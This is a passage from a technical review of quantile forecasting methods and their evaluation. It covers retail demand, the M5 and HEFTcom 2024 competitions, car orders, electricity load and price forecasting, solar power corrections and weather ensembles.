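| M4 monthly | 9,197 | 7,337 | 7,366 |
| M4 yearly | 3,754 | 3,749 | 3,649 |

The gain over the better of the other two was 26% on electricity use and 43% on the daily series, but small or absent on the rest. At single time steps, the new network was about as accurate as the best alternative, so modelling the whole path reduced accuracy little. MQCNN's traffic figure reflects failed training, since its loss at single steps was also several times that of the others.

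Kan and colleagues also generated 500 artificial series with known correlations between 24 time steps and compared these with the correlations in 200 simulated paths from each model. MQCNN's paths had almost no correlation between time steps. DeepAR's correlations were reasonably close to the known ones, and the new network's were closest.

MQCNN's poor totals are to be expected, because each step was drawn independently. Kan and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy of adding a copula or reordering to the same hourly quantiles, so the results don't show whether a forecaster with good hourly quantiles gains anything by replacing them. The entries in the new network's list are also not the quantile levels of individual hours, so a user who wants the 0.9 quantile for 10:00 has to simulate many paths and estimate it from them.

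## Demand forecasting

A shop that sells a product for one day only, such as fresh bread, can base its order on a quantile forecast of tomorrow's demand. Most products keep for longer and take days to arrive, so the right order depends on total demand over several days.

### From quantiles to orders

Suppose the shop orders every Monday and the goods arrive on Thursday. The next order will arrive a week after that, ten days from now. Until then the shop has only the stock on its shelves, any earlier orders still on their way, and today's order. The forecast therefore has to cover the lead time (three days from order to delivery) plus the review time (seven days between orders):

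order = τ quantile of total demand over those ten days − stock on hand − stock on its way

The safety stock is the difference between this quantile and the expected demand over the same ten days.

The newsvendor rule still gives the quantile level, but a leftover unit now goes on sale the following week, so it costs only storage and tied-up money. If a lost sale costs 3 euros and keeping a unit for another week costs 0.10 euros, the level is 3/3.10, or about 0.97. This is an approximation if customers who find an empty shelf buy elsewhere. Stock control therefore needs the upper tail of demand, a point made in *fable.intermittent* (2026), which presents forecasting software for products that sell rarely.

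If demand on each of the ten days independently follows the ten-value forecast, total demand has a mean of 553 and a 0.97 quantile of about 630, so the safety stock is nearly 80 units. Adding up ten daily 0.97 quantiles would give 850. With a stock of 630, the shop runs out before the next delivery about 3 times in 100, usually by only a few units, so it loses well under 1% of its sales. Retailers use "service level" for both the probability of not running out and the share of demand met, which can lead them to choose the wrong quantile.

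A retailer can also fit a formula for the order quantity directly. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) does this with a form of quantile regression that limits the number of input variables.

### The M5 Uncertainty competition

The M5 competition ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020, with one track for point forecasts and one for quantiles. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the quantile track, in which entrants forecast nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series of Walmart's unit sales. The nine were the median and both ends of four central intervals (50%, 67%, 95% and 99%), so the levels ran from 0.005 to 0.995. Each entry covered 28 days and contained about 10.8 million numbers.

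The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. Teams had to forecast sales of each product in each store, as well as totals at eleven higher levels, up to all sales combined.

The score was the scaled pinball loss, averaged over the nine quantile levels. Within each aggregation level, series with higher recent dollar sales had more weight. The twelve aggregation levels had equal weight, according to Lokad, a forecasting company whose team took part. The 30,490 series for single products in single stores therefore carried about 8% of the total weight, while the 154 series in the top nine levels carried 75%.

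Among 909 teams, Everyday Low SPLices won with a score of 0.154, and GoodsForecast came second with 0.159. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winners, Lainder and Wolfinger, trained boosted trees on the pinball loss with the LightGBM library and enlarged the training data with altered copies. In *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023), another team that finished in the gold medal range credited its result to a varied mix of models and careful choice of validation data. The team did not use the fact that the series add up.

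In *Forecasting with trees* (2021), Januschowski, Wang and colleagues suggest that trees did so well because tree software works well without modification, so teams could spend their time on input variables, tuning and combining models. All but one of them worked at Amazon, and they had expected neural networks to win. Neural networks were more fragile. In their test on the product-store series, the recurrent network DeepAR did poorly with its default Student's t output and much better with a distribution for counts. A relative of the 2017 multi-horizon quantile network did well with its default settings.

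### Gains over simple methods

de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, give detailed results for their entry, which came sixth with a score of 0.162. The table compares it with three of the organisers' benchmarks: the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts from past values and errors.

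| Aggregation level | Series | Score | Gain over seasonal naive | Gain over exponential smoothing | Gain over ARIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sales | 1 | 0.081 | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| State | 3 | 0.097 | 52% | 39% | 34% |
| Store | 10 | 0.119 | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Category | 3 | 0.102 | 50% | 33% | 31% |
| Department | 7 | 0.121 | 46% | 31% | 28% |
| State and category | 9 | 0.120 | 46% | 33% | 29% |
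| State and department | 21 | 0.142 | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.141 | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.175 | 33% | 15% | 13% |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.304 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.274 | 21% | 7% | 8% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 27% | 12% | 13% |

The gains are large for totals over many products, where calendar effects such as weekdays and holidays explain much of the variation, but small for single products. The entry by de Rezende and colleagues had the best score of all teams on the product-store series, yet it beat ARIMA by only 13%. Its gains were even smaller for a product's total sales over a state or the whole country. To get those totals, the team added up simulated sales as if stores were independent. If a product becomes popular in all stores at once, the resulting distribution of the total is too narrow,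 which may explain the weaker results.

The gains also vary by quantile level:

| Quantile level | Score | Gain over seasonal naive | Gain over exponential smoothing | Gain over ARIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 0.056 | 41% | 25% | 22% |
| 0.165 | 0.201 | 46% | 29% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 43% | 26% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.332 | 30% | 17% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.283 | 30% | 17% | 17% |
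| 0.835 | 0.229 | 34% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.975 | 0.061 | 40% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 0.017 | 37% | 29% | 23% |

*Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the submitted quantiles by aggregation level and quantile level and compares the results with theoretical predictions. Theory is needed because even when a forecast of a normal distribution is perfect, its loss at level 0.995 is under 4% of its loss at the median. For the sixth-placed entry, this ratio was 5%.

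The two highest levels, which matter most for safety stock, made up only about 5% of that entry's score. A team could therefore rank high in the M5 with mediocre forecasts of the upper tail for single products. The quantiles were also for single days, whereas a shop needs quantiles of total demand over the lead time plus the review time.

The ranking of close competitors is uncertain too. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, found that the M5's setup gave less stable rankings than other error measures, mainly because of the aggregation and the scaling. The final scores also came from a single 28-day period, so the gap of 0.005 between the top two teams may not have lasted into the next month.

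Five days before the M5 competition launched, its organisers wrote down ten predictions about its findings. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* reviews those predictions and concludes that simple methods fitted to one series at a time may still be competitive for detailed series and for the tails, which is consistent with the small gains for single products.

### Zeros, whole numbers and empty shelves

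Retailers often sort products by how often and how evenly they sell. A common rule, which Long and colleagues use, divides the days since a product's first sale by the days with a sale. Sales count as infrequent if the result is above 1.32, which means the product sells on fewer than about three days in four. De Rezende and colleagues report that 73% of the M5's product-store series were "intermittent" (infrequent sales of similar size) and 17% "lumpy" (infrequent sales of very different sizes). The other 10% sold more often. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, found only small differences between the M5 series and those of two other grocery retailers. Online shops have even more days without a sale per product, because they can list many slow sellers.

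A product might sell nothing on 60% of days, one unit on 25%, two on 10% and three on 5%. Its median daily sales are then 0 and its 0.95 quantile is 2. Over a lead time plus review time of 21 days, the daily medians add up to 0 and the daily 0.95 quantiles to 42. If the days are independent, expected sales over the period are 12.6 and the 0.95 quantile of the total is about 19, so neither sum is useful for deciding how much to order.

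Demand is often counted in whole units, so the share of outcomes at or below a quantile can exceed the quantile's level. For example, the 0.75 quantile may be 1 unit even though 85% of outcomes are at or below 1. A model trained on the pinball loss may forecast a fraction, such as 0.7 units, but this does not lower the expected loss, which is linear between whole numbers and therefore reaches its minimum at a whole number.

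A recorded zero can mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. The M5 data don't distinguish the two, so de Rezende and colleagues left stockouts out of their model. The competition therefore tested forecasts of sales, not demand. Treating sales as demand underestimates demand most for fast-selling products. Dropping the days when the product sold out doesn't solve this, because those tend to be the busiest days. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) provides fresh-food sales data with the stockouts marked, so researchers can test methods for estimating the missing demand.

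### Quantile models and count distributions

The alternative to a quantile model for such products is a distribution over the whole numbers from 0 up. The simplest is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, but retail sales nearly always vary more than that. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter for the extra variance. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, it gives a 58% chance of no sales and a 0.99 quantile of 8, compared with 37% and 4 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

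De Rezende and colleagues built their M5 entry on the negative binomial:

1. Compute seasonal factors for each department in each store, such as the effect of Saturdays, of holidays and of the days when the state pays out food aid.
2. Divide a product's past sales by these factors and smooth the result, so that recent days count more. This gives its current sales level.
3. Multiply the level by tomorrow's factor to get the mean of tomorrow's distribution, and draw a random sales figure from it.
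4. Update the level with this figure, move on to the next day, and repeat until the path covers 28 days.

They simulated 10,000 paths per product. A shop can total the demand in each path over its lead time and review time, then take the quantile it needs from those totals. To use a quantile model instead, the shop would have to train it on totals for that period.

In *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, Ziel (2021) tested seven count distributions on the product-store series after the competition. Ziel sorted the products into 100 groups and fitted linear formulas for each parameter of the distribution, including the one that sets the spread. Average pinball loss was 8.4% lower than ARIMA's with the negative binomial and 8.1% lower with the Poisson, while two of the seven distributions did worse than ARIMA. Picking the best-fitting distribution for each group increased the reduction to 10.5%, compared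 with about 12% for the best competition entries at this level. The formulas did not include prices, holidays or food aid.

A Poisson distribution with a separate parameter for extra zeros fitted best for only about 6% of the products, so most of the zeros result from sales varying more than the Poisson allows.

It is unclear which approach is better in general, because the overall winner used quantile models, the best entry for single products in single stores used a count distribution, and the two entries differed in many other ways. In practice, a count distribution needs only one model, whereas the quantile approach needed nine for the M5. Its quantiles also cannot cross, and it can use data from stockouts. If the shop sold out at three units, the model can be fitted using the probability that demand was three or more, whereas the plain pinball loss needs the exact demand. However, the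 chosen distribution may have the wrong shape, especially in the tail.

Recent work has tried to improve forecasts of the distribution's tails. The Tweedie distribution assigns a positive probability to zero sales and a continuous density to positive sales, and many M5 teams used it to train tree models that forecast mean sales. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) compares it with the negative binomial in the same model and reports better forecasts from the Tweedie, especially at the highest quantiles. The *fable.intermittent* software includes a new, simpler Tweedie model based on exponential smoothing.

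Any quantile model of demand should first beat a benchmark that uses the quantiles of the product's own past sales as its forecast. According to *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026), this benchmark is competitive for products with many periods without sales, although it ignores weekdays, trends and everything else about the date.

Computing time also matters. Several of Long's co-authors work at Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace that sells over half a million different products a day. Long and colleagues forecast sales for groups of products, split each forecast among the products in proportion to their past sales, and assume a Poisson or negative binomial distribution for each product. On the M5 data, this method would have placed in the top 50.

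### Automobile demand

Cars sell in small numbers per variant, but car order data look different from grocery data. *Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 years of monthly orders from a German premium manufacturer, covering 501 product types in 23 markets, for a total of 4,386 series. Three of the four authors work at BMW. None of the series was intermittent, but 79% were erratic, meaning that orders came regularly but in very different amounts.

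They forecast six months ahead at the M5's nine quantile levels, training a separate set of boosted trees for each level. They tested the forecasts on seven overlapping periods in the final year. For product types, the best method averaged direct and recursive forecasts from models trained on different groups of series, such as all cars with the same body type. They scored the forecasts with scaled pinball loss, without weighting by sales.

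| Series | Number | Best statistical method | Best boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole brand | 1 | 0.334 | 0.233 |
| Market | 23 | 0.362 | 0.202 |
| Market and product cluster | 115 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
| Market and product line | 412 | 0.362 | 0.145 |
| Market and product type | 4,386 | 0.310 | 0.128 |

The trees reduced the loss by 30% for the brand and by 59% for product types, the reverse of the M5 pattern. But the statistical methods seem to have had poor quantiles. Repeating a point forecast at all nine levels gives a pinball loss of half the absolute error, and most of these methods scored slightly worse than that would suggest. The comparison with DeepAR is more informative. DeepAR scored 0.182 on product types, and the best trees reduced that loss by 30%.

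For the whole brand, repeating the latest month's orders gave a lower point error (0.640) than the best tree model (0.750), although the tree models gave better quantile forecasts.

A factory also needs forecasts in whole cars, with the forecasts for individual variants adding up to the forecast for their total. If three variants have forecasts of 0.4 cars each, rounding gives 0 for each variant and 1 for their total. Nahrendorf and colleagues wrote an optimisation programme that finds the whole numbers that add up and are closest to the original forecasts at all levels of the hierarchy. It ran in seconds and avoided the loss of accuracy that rounding often caused. So far it works only for point forecasts, not quantiles.

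### Costs and stock levels

Little public information exists on how much money or stock companies save by using quantile forecasts. The M5 and the automobile study measured only forecast errors. Nahrendorf and colleagues cite gains from related methods in other decisions, including lower staffing costs at an airport and higher sales at an online shop that predicted delivery times better, but neither example involved ordering stock.

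The VN2 Inventory Planning Competition came closer, because it scored orders by their cost. Participants ordered every week with a lead time of two weeks, so each order had to cover about three weeks of demand. They paid for lost sales and for stock they held. The winner's report, *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), describes one forecasting model for all products, followed by a separate step that used the costs to turn its forecasts into orders. The model used data on past stockouts, scaled each series and gave recent weeks more weight. The costs were simulated, and the winning entry differed from others in both forecasts and ordering rules, so its success doesn't show how much a shop would save from better quantiles alone.

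A retailer can estimate how a new forecast would change the costs of shortages and leftover stock by replaying past orders with the old and new forecasts, using total demand over its lead time and review time. The estimate is reliable only if the retailer's records show when products were out of stock.

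## Energy forecasting

Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, and both they and electricity traders plan from day-ahead forecasts. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, the guide to the OpenSTEF energy forecasting software, lists decisions about reserves, grid congestion and market bids as direct uses of quantiles. An operator buying reserve power needs to know how high demand could go, and might plan for the 0.95 quantile. An operator worried about congestion compares a cable's limit with a high quantile of the flow. If the limit is 100 megawatts and the 0.95 quantile is 104, the chance of an overload is above 5%, and the operator can pay customers in advance to use less. A trader has to choose how much electricity to sell before knowing how much a wind farm will produce.

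Quantiles also suit these distributions because they can be bounded or skewed. Solar output cannot fall below zero, and over much of a turbine's range wind power grows with the cube of the wind speed. If the forecast is 8 metres per second, a wind of 7 metres per second gives 33% less power than expected, and a wind of 9 metres per second gives 42% more.

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) made quantile scoring standard in the field. It covered load (electricity demand), prices, wind power and solar power, and scored entries by the pinball loss. Its results made tree-based models popular for wind and solar power.

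### HEFTcom 2024

Ten years later, a live competition used the same score. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) describe HEFTcom, which they organised, in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*. Teams forecast the combined output of the 1.2-gigawatt Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and about 2.4 gigawatts of solar panels in the east of England. By 09:20 UTC on each of the 90 days from 20 February to 19 May 2024, they submitted the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 for every half-hour of the next day, or 432 numbers a day. No team could tune its model on the outcomes, because they were not yet known.

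Of the 66 teams that submitted forecasts, 24 completed the competition. The table shows the five best. The scores are average pinball losses in megawatt-hours (MWh) per half-hour. The portfolio could produce at most about 1,800 MWh in a half-hour. The last column comes from a separate trading track.

| Team | Score | 8:00 to 20:00 | Overnight | Trading revenue (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
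| SVK | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 | 88.88 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 | 88.07 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 | 88.29 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 | 88.18 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 | 87.67 |

The organisers' simple benchmark scored 53.58. It did not account for a fault in the wind farm's export cable, which had limited output since January. The fault also led to errors in many teams' forecasts, because the training data contained no similar period. On 23 March, the wind farm stopped for seven hours because electricity prices were negative, and none of the teams predicted the shutdown.

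In a live competition, mistakes that a study on past data would hide also affect the score. The team ProbProfit submitted one absurd value for the 0.4 quantile of a single half-hour, and its average score became 2.6 billion MWh instead of 29.47 MWh. A check against the portfolio's capacity would have caught the error.

### The winning method

Team SVK built its forecast in stages:

1. Take three weather forecasts: the German and American ones that the organisers supplied, and a Norwegian one that the team added.
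2. For each weather source, train one CatBoost model for wind and one for solar. Each of these six models predicts all nine quantiles. The inputs are weather values at points on a map, the same values earlier and later in time, their changes, and the calendar.
3. Cut off any quantile that exceeds the capacity available that day, using the wind farm's public outage notices.
4. For wind and solar separately, combine the three models. At each level, a linear quantile regression takes all 27 predicted quantiles (three models with nine levels each) as inputs.
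5. Add the wind and solar forecasts level by level, with a small adjustment for the correlation between them.

If one weather forecast failed to arrive, the team filled the gap with predictions from the other models.

Adding quantiles level by level is generally wrong, as the section on combining forecasts explained, but the team found that its correction for this made very little difference. At night the problem disappears, because solar output is zero. Team GEB combined the two sources more carefully. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how GEB estimated 101 quantiles each for wind and solar, then computed the distribution of the sum by convolution. For each total, convolution adds up the probabilities of all pairs of wind and solar output that produce it, treating the two as independent.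 GEB came fourth, so errors elsewhere in the forecasts probably mattered more than this step.

The third weather source probably mattered a great deal. In SVK's tests on 2023 data, it improved the pinball score by 8%. If the gain was the same in the competition, SVK would have scored about 24.1 without it and finished behind UI BUD, which used only the supplied weather forecasts. *The HEFTCom2024 winning model* (Olauson, Viotti and Huss, 2026), the team's own account, also attributes the win to the separate wind and solar models, the handling of the cable fault and never missing a submission. The organisers filled missed days with the benchmark forecast, so missing a day hurt a team's score.

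Most teams used boosted trees, so that choice alone didn't separate good teams from weak ones. Top teams tended to choose input variables by testing them on held-out data, while lower-ranked teams relied more on exploring the data beforehand. Rnt, which placed third, used no trees and instead fed the internal representations of its own AI weather models into neural networks.

### How a biased forecast came second

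UI BUD's quantiles were consistently too high, especially at night, when the portfolio produced only wind power. Browell and colleagues suggest that the cable fault may have caused this.

A biased forecast can still score well because the expected pinball loss is nearly flat close to its minimum. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster has the right spread but puts every quantile a quarter of a standard deviation too high. About 60% of outcomes fall below the median forecast, which looks bad on a calibration plot, but the average loss over the nine quantile levels is only 3% above the minimum. Predicting the weather's effect well enough to narrow the distribution by 5% would more than offset the increase.

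UI BUD had the lowest daytime score of all teams but finished second because its overnight score was 17% higher than SVK's. Subtracting a constant from its overnight forecasts would probably have reduced that difference.

### From forecasts to bids

In the trading track, teams also decided how much of the next day's electricity to sell in advance. Write x for the amount sold, y for the amount produced, D for the day-ahead price and S for the imbalance price, at which the market settles any difference between x and y. The revenue for each half-hour was

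revenue = x · D + (y − x) · [S − 0.07 · (y − x)]

The term with 0.07 represents a team's own effect on the imbalance price. A surplus lowers the price the team receives, and a shortage raises the price it pays. The same formula can be written as

revenue = y · D + (y − x) · (S − D) − 0.07 · (y − x)²

Setting the slope in x to zero gives the optimal bid:

x = y − (S − D) / 0.14

If the day-ahead and imbalance prices are equal, the best bid is the amount produced. If the imbalance price is 14 pounds per MWh below the day-ahead price, the best bid is 100 MWh more than production. The seller buys back the missing 100 MWh at the lower price and earns 100 × 14 − 0.07 × 100² = 700 pounds more than it would by bidding exactly what it produces.

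Nobody knows y, S or D at the time of the bid. Since revenue is quadratic in x, the bid with the highest expected revenue uses their expected values, so it depends on mean production and not on a quantile. The newsvendor rule doesn't apply because surpluses and shortfalls face the same imbalance price and the penalty grows with the square of the imbalance. Many teams bid their median forecast as an approximation of the mean.

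Teams with better forecasts nevertheless tended to earn more. Browell and colleagues fitted a line to revenue against pinball score for the teams scoring below 31 MWh, leaving out an outlier. Each MWh of improvement in the score was associated with 180,000 pounds more revenue over the three months, with a 95% confidence interval from 110,000 to 250,000. The group of teams was small, and those with better forecasts may also have been better at trading.

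Three teams (SVK, GEB and Ihubex) each earned over 500,000 pounds more by bidding strategically than they would have by bidding their median. No other team gained more than 150,000. On the fitted line, 500,000 pounds is worth an improvement of about 2.8 MWh, or more than 10% of the winner's score. The teams had different ways of anticipating the gap between the two prices:

- SVK calculated what the optimal bid would have been for each past half-hour and trained boosted trees to predict it from the team's output forecasts, the calendar and average prices.
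- GEB used the fact that the average price gap follows a regular pattern through the day.
- Ihubex forecast the prices with several models and applied rules of thumb to limit the risk. It came only 12th in forecasting but seventh in trading.

Even SVK moved its bid away from the median in the right direction only 56% of the time. The strategy was also risky. In the worst 5% of half-hours SVK lost at least 591 pounds, while Rnt, which mostly bid its median, lost at least 43. Rnt still came second in trading. Its unusual weather model may have helped, because imbalance prices depend on the whole market's forecast errors, and a team that makes different errors pays less for them.

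Bidding a perfect forecast of production would have earned 92.0 million pounds, about 3 million more than SVK earned. Knowing the prices as well would have raised this to 105.2 million. Nobody can come close to that figure, but the difference is a reason to put some effort into price forecasts. These amounts are only indicative, because the competition left out trading during the day and the real effect of a bid on prices is less regular than the fixed 0.07.

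### Load from one household to a thousand

HEFTcom's quantile forecasts were for a large portfolio. For electricity load, the best type of forecast depends on how many customers it covers. In *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression*, Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues used half-hourly readings from 3,639 Irish homes between July 2009 and December 2010. They trained their models on the first 12 months and forecast the rest up to a day ahead, for 1,000 single homes and for 100 totals, each the combined load of 1,000 randomly chosen homes.

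The study compared two models with the same inputs (recent load, calendar and temperature) and the same boosting method. One predicted 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, and sorted them. The other predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution, using the square root of the load for single homes.

For single homes, quantile regression had a lower CRPS than the normal distributions, which were too narrow. A home's load is low for most of the day and jumps when someone switches on an oven, and a normal distribution describes this badly even after a square-root transformation. Recent load helps little in predicting when someone will cook tomorrow, so beyond the first few hours quantile regression was only about as good as a much simpler method, which takes the quantiles of the home's past load at the same time of day.

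The normal distribution did better for the totals, where the quantile forecasts were wider than necessary. The sum of many separate loads is close to normal by the central limit theorem. If the homes were independent, the skewness of a total over 1,000 homes would be about one thirtieth of a single home's.

If the distribution is normal, a model that assumes this needs less data, because every observation helps to estimate the mean and variance. With independent observations, estimating the 0.9 quantile directly from the sample takes 1.6 times as many observations as calculating it from the estimated mean and variance with the same precision. For the 0.99 quantile, it takes 3.8 times as many. The normal model was also much faster to fit.

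The margins may differ elsewhere. The homes' meters did not record heating or cooling, the main ways weather affects load, and the models received actual rather than forecast temperatures.

Load is hardest to forecast during hot and cold spells, because the training data contain few of them. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, tested a network that forecasts seven quantiles on five American and European grids. Its 90% intervals contained 89.6% of outcomes in heatwaves and 90.1% in cold snaps, while those of an older recurrent network contained 64.7% and 67.2%. Its CRPS was 7.4% lower than that of a group of separately trained networks in ordinary day-ahead forecasts for PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. These figures need independent confirmation, because parts of the paper are unintelligible and the recurrent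 network was designed for point forecasts.

### French prices before and during a crisis

Electricity prices can start to behave differently within weeks, which makes models trained on past prices less reliable. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, trained five kinds of quantile model on prices from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. To save computing time, they forecast five hours of each day. From September 2021, prices rose steeply and became far more erratic as gas and carbon prices climbed.

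Before September 2021, only two of the five models, quantile regression forests and an additive model, reached the stated coverage. Afterwards none did, even though retraining on recent data had widened their intervals.

Conformal correction widens intervals according to past errors, but its usual form for time series did not solve the problem. That form fits the model on the older part of the data and measures its errors on the newer part. With four years of data split in half, the model that forecasts tomorrow's price was fitted on data at least two years old. In a crisis its errors are large, and the intervals are both unreliable and wide.

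Dutot and colleagues refit the model for every day in the calibration set, using the data just before that day. Each measured error then comes from a forecast made one day ahead, as in real use. Before September 2021, this version reached the stated coverage with shorter intervals. Afterwards, it brought linear quantile regression much closer to the stated coverage but still fell short. Another version, which also adjusts the level after each miss and averages over several step sizes, came even closer.

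The best results came from applying this last correction to every model and averaging the corrected forecasts, with weights that depend on recent pinball losses. Dutot and colleagues set the weights separately for the two ends of each interval. For the 95% and 98% intervals, forests got most of the weight at the lower end and the additive model got most of it at the upper end. An additive model, unlike a forest, can forecast prices above the highest one in its training data. Around October 2021 the weights became almost equal because every model was forecasting poorly.

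They also chose which version of the average to present after seeing its results on the test data, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The crisis period covers about four months of a single event, so the ranking of methods in that period is less certain than the failure of the uncorrected models.

### Seven methods for solar power

Solar power forecasts usually start from a weather forecast. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) compares ways to correct solar power forecasts at seven plants in Hungary. A physical model of each plant converted 51 simulations of the next day's weather into 51 values for its output. The statistical methods for correcting these values were fitted to data from 2019 to 2022 and tested on data from 2023.

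Three of the methods assume a normal distribution cut off at zero and at the plant's capacity, and the other four estimate quantiles. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage of the plants' average daytime output, along with its miscalibration (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better).

| Method | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected simulations | 21.33 | 7.63 | 36.14 |
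| Normal, linear formula | 18.95 | 1.66 | 32.54 |
| Normal, boosted formula | 18.96 | 1.53 | 32.40 |
| Normal, neural network | 18.58 | 1.97 | 33.22 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 0.46 | 31.64 |
| Quantile neural network | 18.18 | 0.44 | 32.09 |
| Bernstein polynomial network | 18.19 | 0.83 | 32.48 |
| Non-crossing quantile network | 18.20 | 0.47 | 32.10 |

The uncorrected simulations were too high on average and far too close together, so intervals that should have contained 96% of outcomes contained about 67% at best. All the corrections widened the intervals, which reduced discrimination somewhat but removed most of the miscalibration. Every correction achieved most of the best method's improvement in CRPS, with the simplest cutting it by 11% and the best by 15%.

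The three quantile networks performed almost equally well, and their advantage over the other four methods was statistically significant. Designs that prevent quantiles from crossing did not improve accuracy here, perhaps because four years of data left little for a constraint to fix. The methods based on the normal distribution gave very narrow intervals on mornings with a forecast of clear sky. The quantile methods were better calibrated because they left some probability for much lower output in case clouds appeared.

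All seven methods took as input only the 51 output values or summaries of them. A network that also received temperature or cloud forecasts might do better, although an earlier study that tried this found only minor improvements.

### Live benchmarks in 2026

The results so far come from models trained on local data. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) is a live benchmark that compares such models with pretrained ones, which don't need local training. It covers next-day forecasts of price, wind power, solar power and load in six European market zones, including Germany, France and two parts of Denmark. The researchers run every model themselves at 11:30, half an hour before the market closes, on the same frozen inputs. Forecasts can include the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, but the rankings use absolute error, so they mainly measure the accuracy of the median.

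Over the first 32 days, in October and early November 2026, weather forecasts affected the error much more than the choice of pretrained model did. The table shows how the error changed when a model received these forecasts in addition to the past values of the series. For prices, the extra inputs also included a load forecast and fuel costs.

| Model | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
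| Chronos-2 | −34% | −67% | −57% | −4% |
| TimesFM-3 | −33% | −73% | −61% | −1% |
| Timestral | −21% | −72% | −53% | −3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −15% | −65% | −48% | +31% |

The past month of wind power contains almost no information about tomorrow's wind. Results for load changed little because load mostly repeats daily and weekly patterns, which a model can learn from the history. TimesFM 2.5 used the extra inputs only through a linear regression on 28 days of data, which extrapolated badly for load. GIFT-Eval ranks models mostly on forecasts from a series' own past, so its rankings are a poor guide for wind and solar power.

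With the weather inputs, the best single pretrained models had 27% to 30% of the error from repeating last week's values, and boosted trees trained on two years of local data had 29%. The median of the forecasts from five pretrained models and these trees had 24%, but this combination had run for only 14 days. For wind and solar power, the best single pretrained models had 16% to 22% more error than the grid operators' forecasts. A month of autumn weather is too short to rank the leading models reliably.

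*FETS Benchmark* (2026) compared pretrained models with locally trained trees on 54 sets of past energy data. According to Genov and colleagues' summary, pretrained models with weather inputs were the most accurate overall.

Evidence from live tests of quantile forecasts is still scarce. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where anyone can submit forecasts before the market closes. The platform accepts quantiles and can score them by CRPS and the weighted interval score, but its first challenges are mainly for point forecasts.

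## Weather forecasting

Many of the energy forecasts above start from a weather forecast, which is itself uncertain. Weather services express this uncertainty by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small changes to its physics. Together the runs form an ensemble, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the best-known example, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It produces 51 members four times a day, up to 15 days ahead, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*.

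The members of an ensemble forecast are simulated samples, so sorting them gives quantiles. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 intervals that 50 sorted members create, including the two beyond the lowest and highest members. The lowest member is then the 1/51 quantile, the highest is the 50/51 quantile, and the range between them should contain 49/51 of outcomes, or about 96%.

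### Why raw ensembles are biased and too narrow

The range of a real ensemble contains far fewer outcomes than it should. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, checked a 20-member ensemble from the German weather service against hourly gusts at 175 stations. The range of the members should have contained 90.5% of the gusts but contained only 48%.

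Weather forecasts contain errors that recur day after day, partly because the models work with averages over grid cells several kilometres wide. Temperature typically falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a station 300 metres above the average altitude of its grid cell will be about 2 °C colder than the forecast. Valleys and coastlines cause other recurring errors.

Ensemble members are also too similar. They share one model or a few, so a flaw in a model moves many of them in the same direction without adding to their spread. The problem is worst in the first days of a forecast. Kocsis and Baran found that the coverage of raw wind speed ensembles improved at longer horizons because the members drifted apart.

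### Correcting an ensemble at one station

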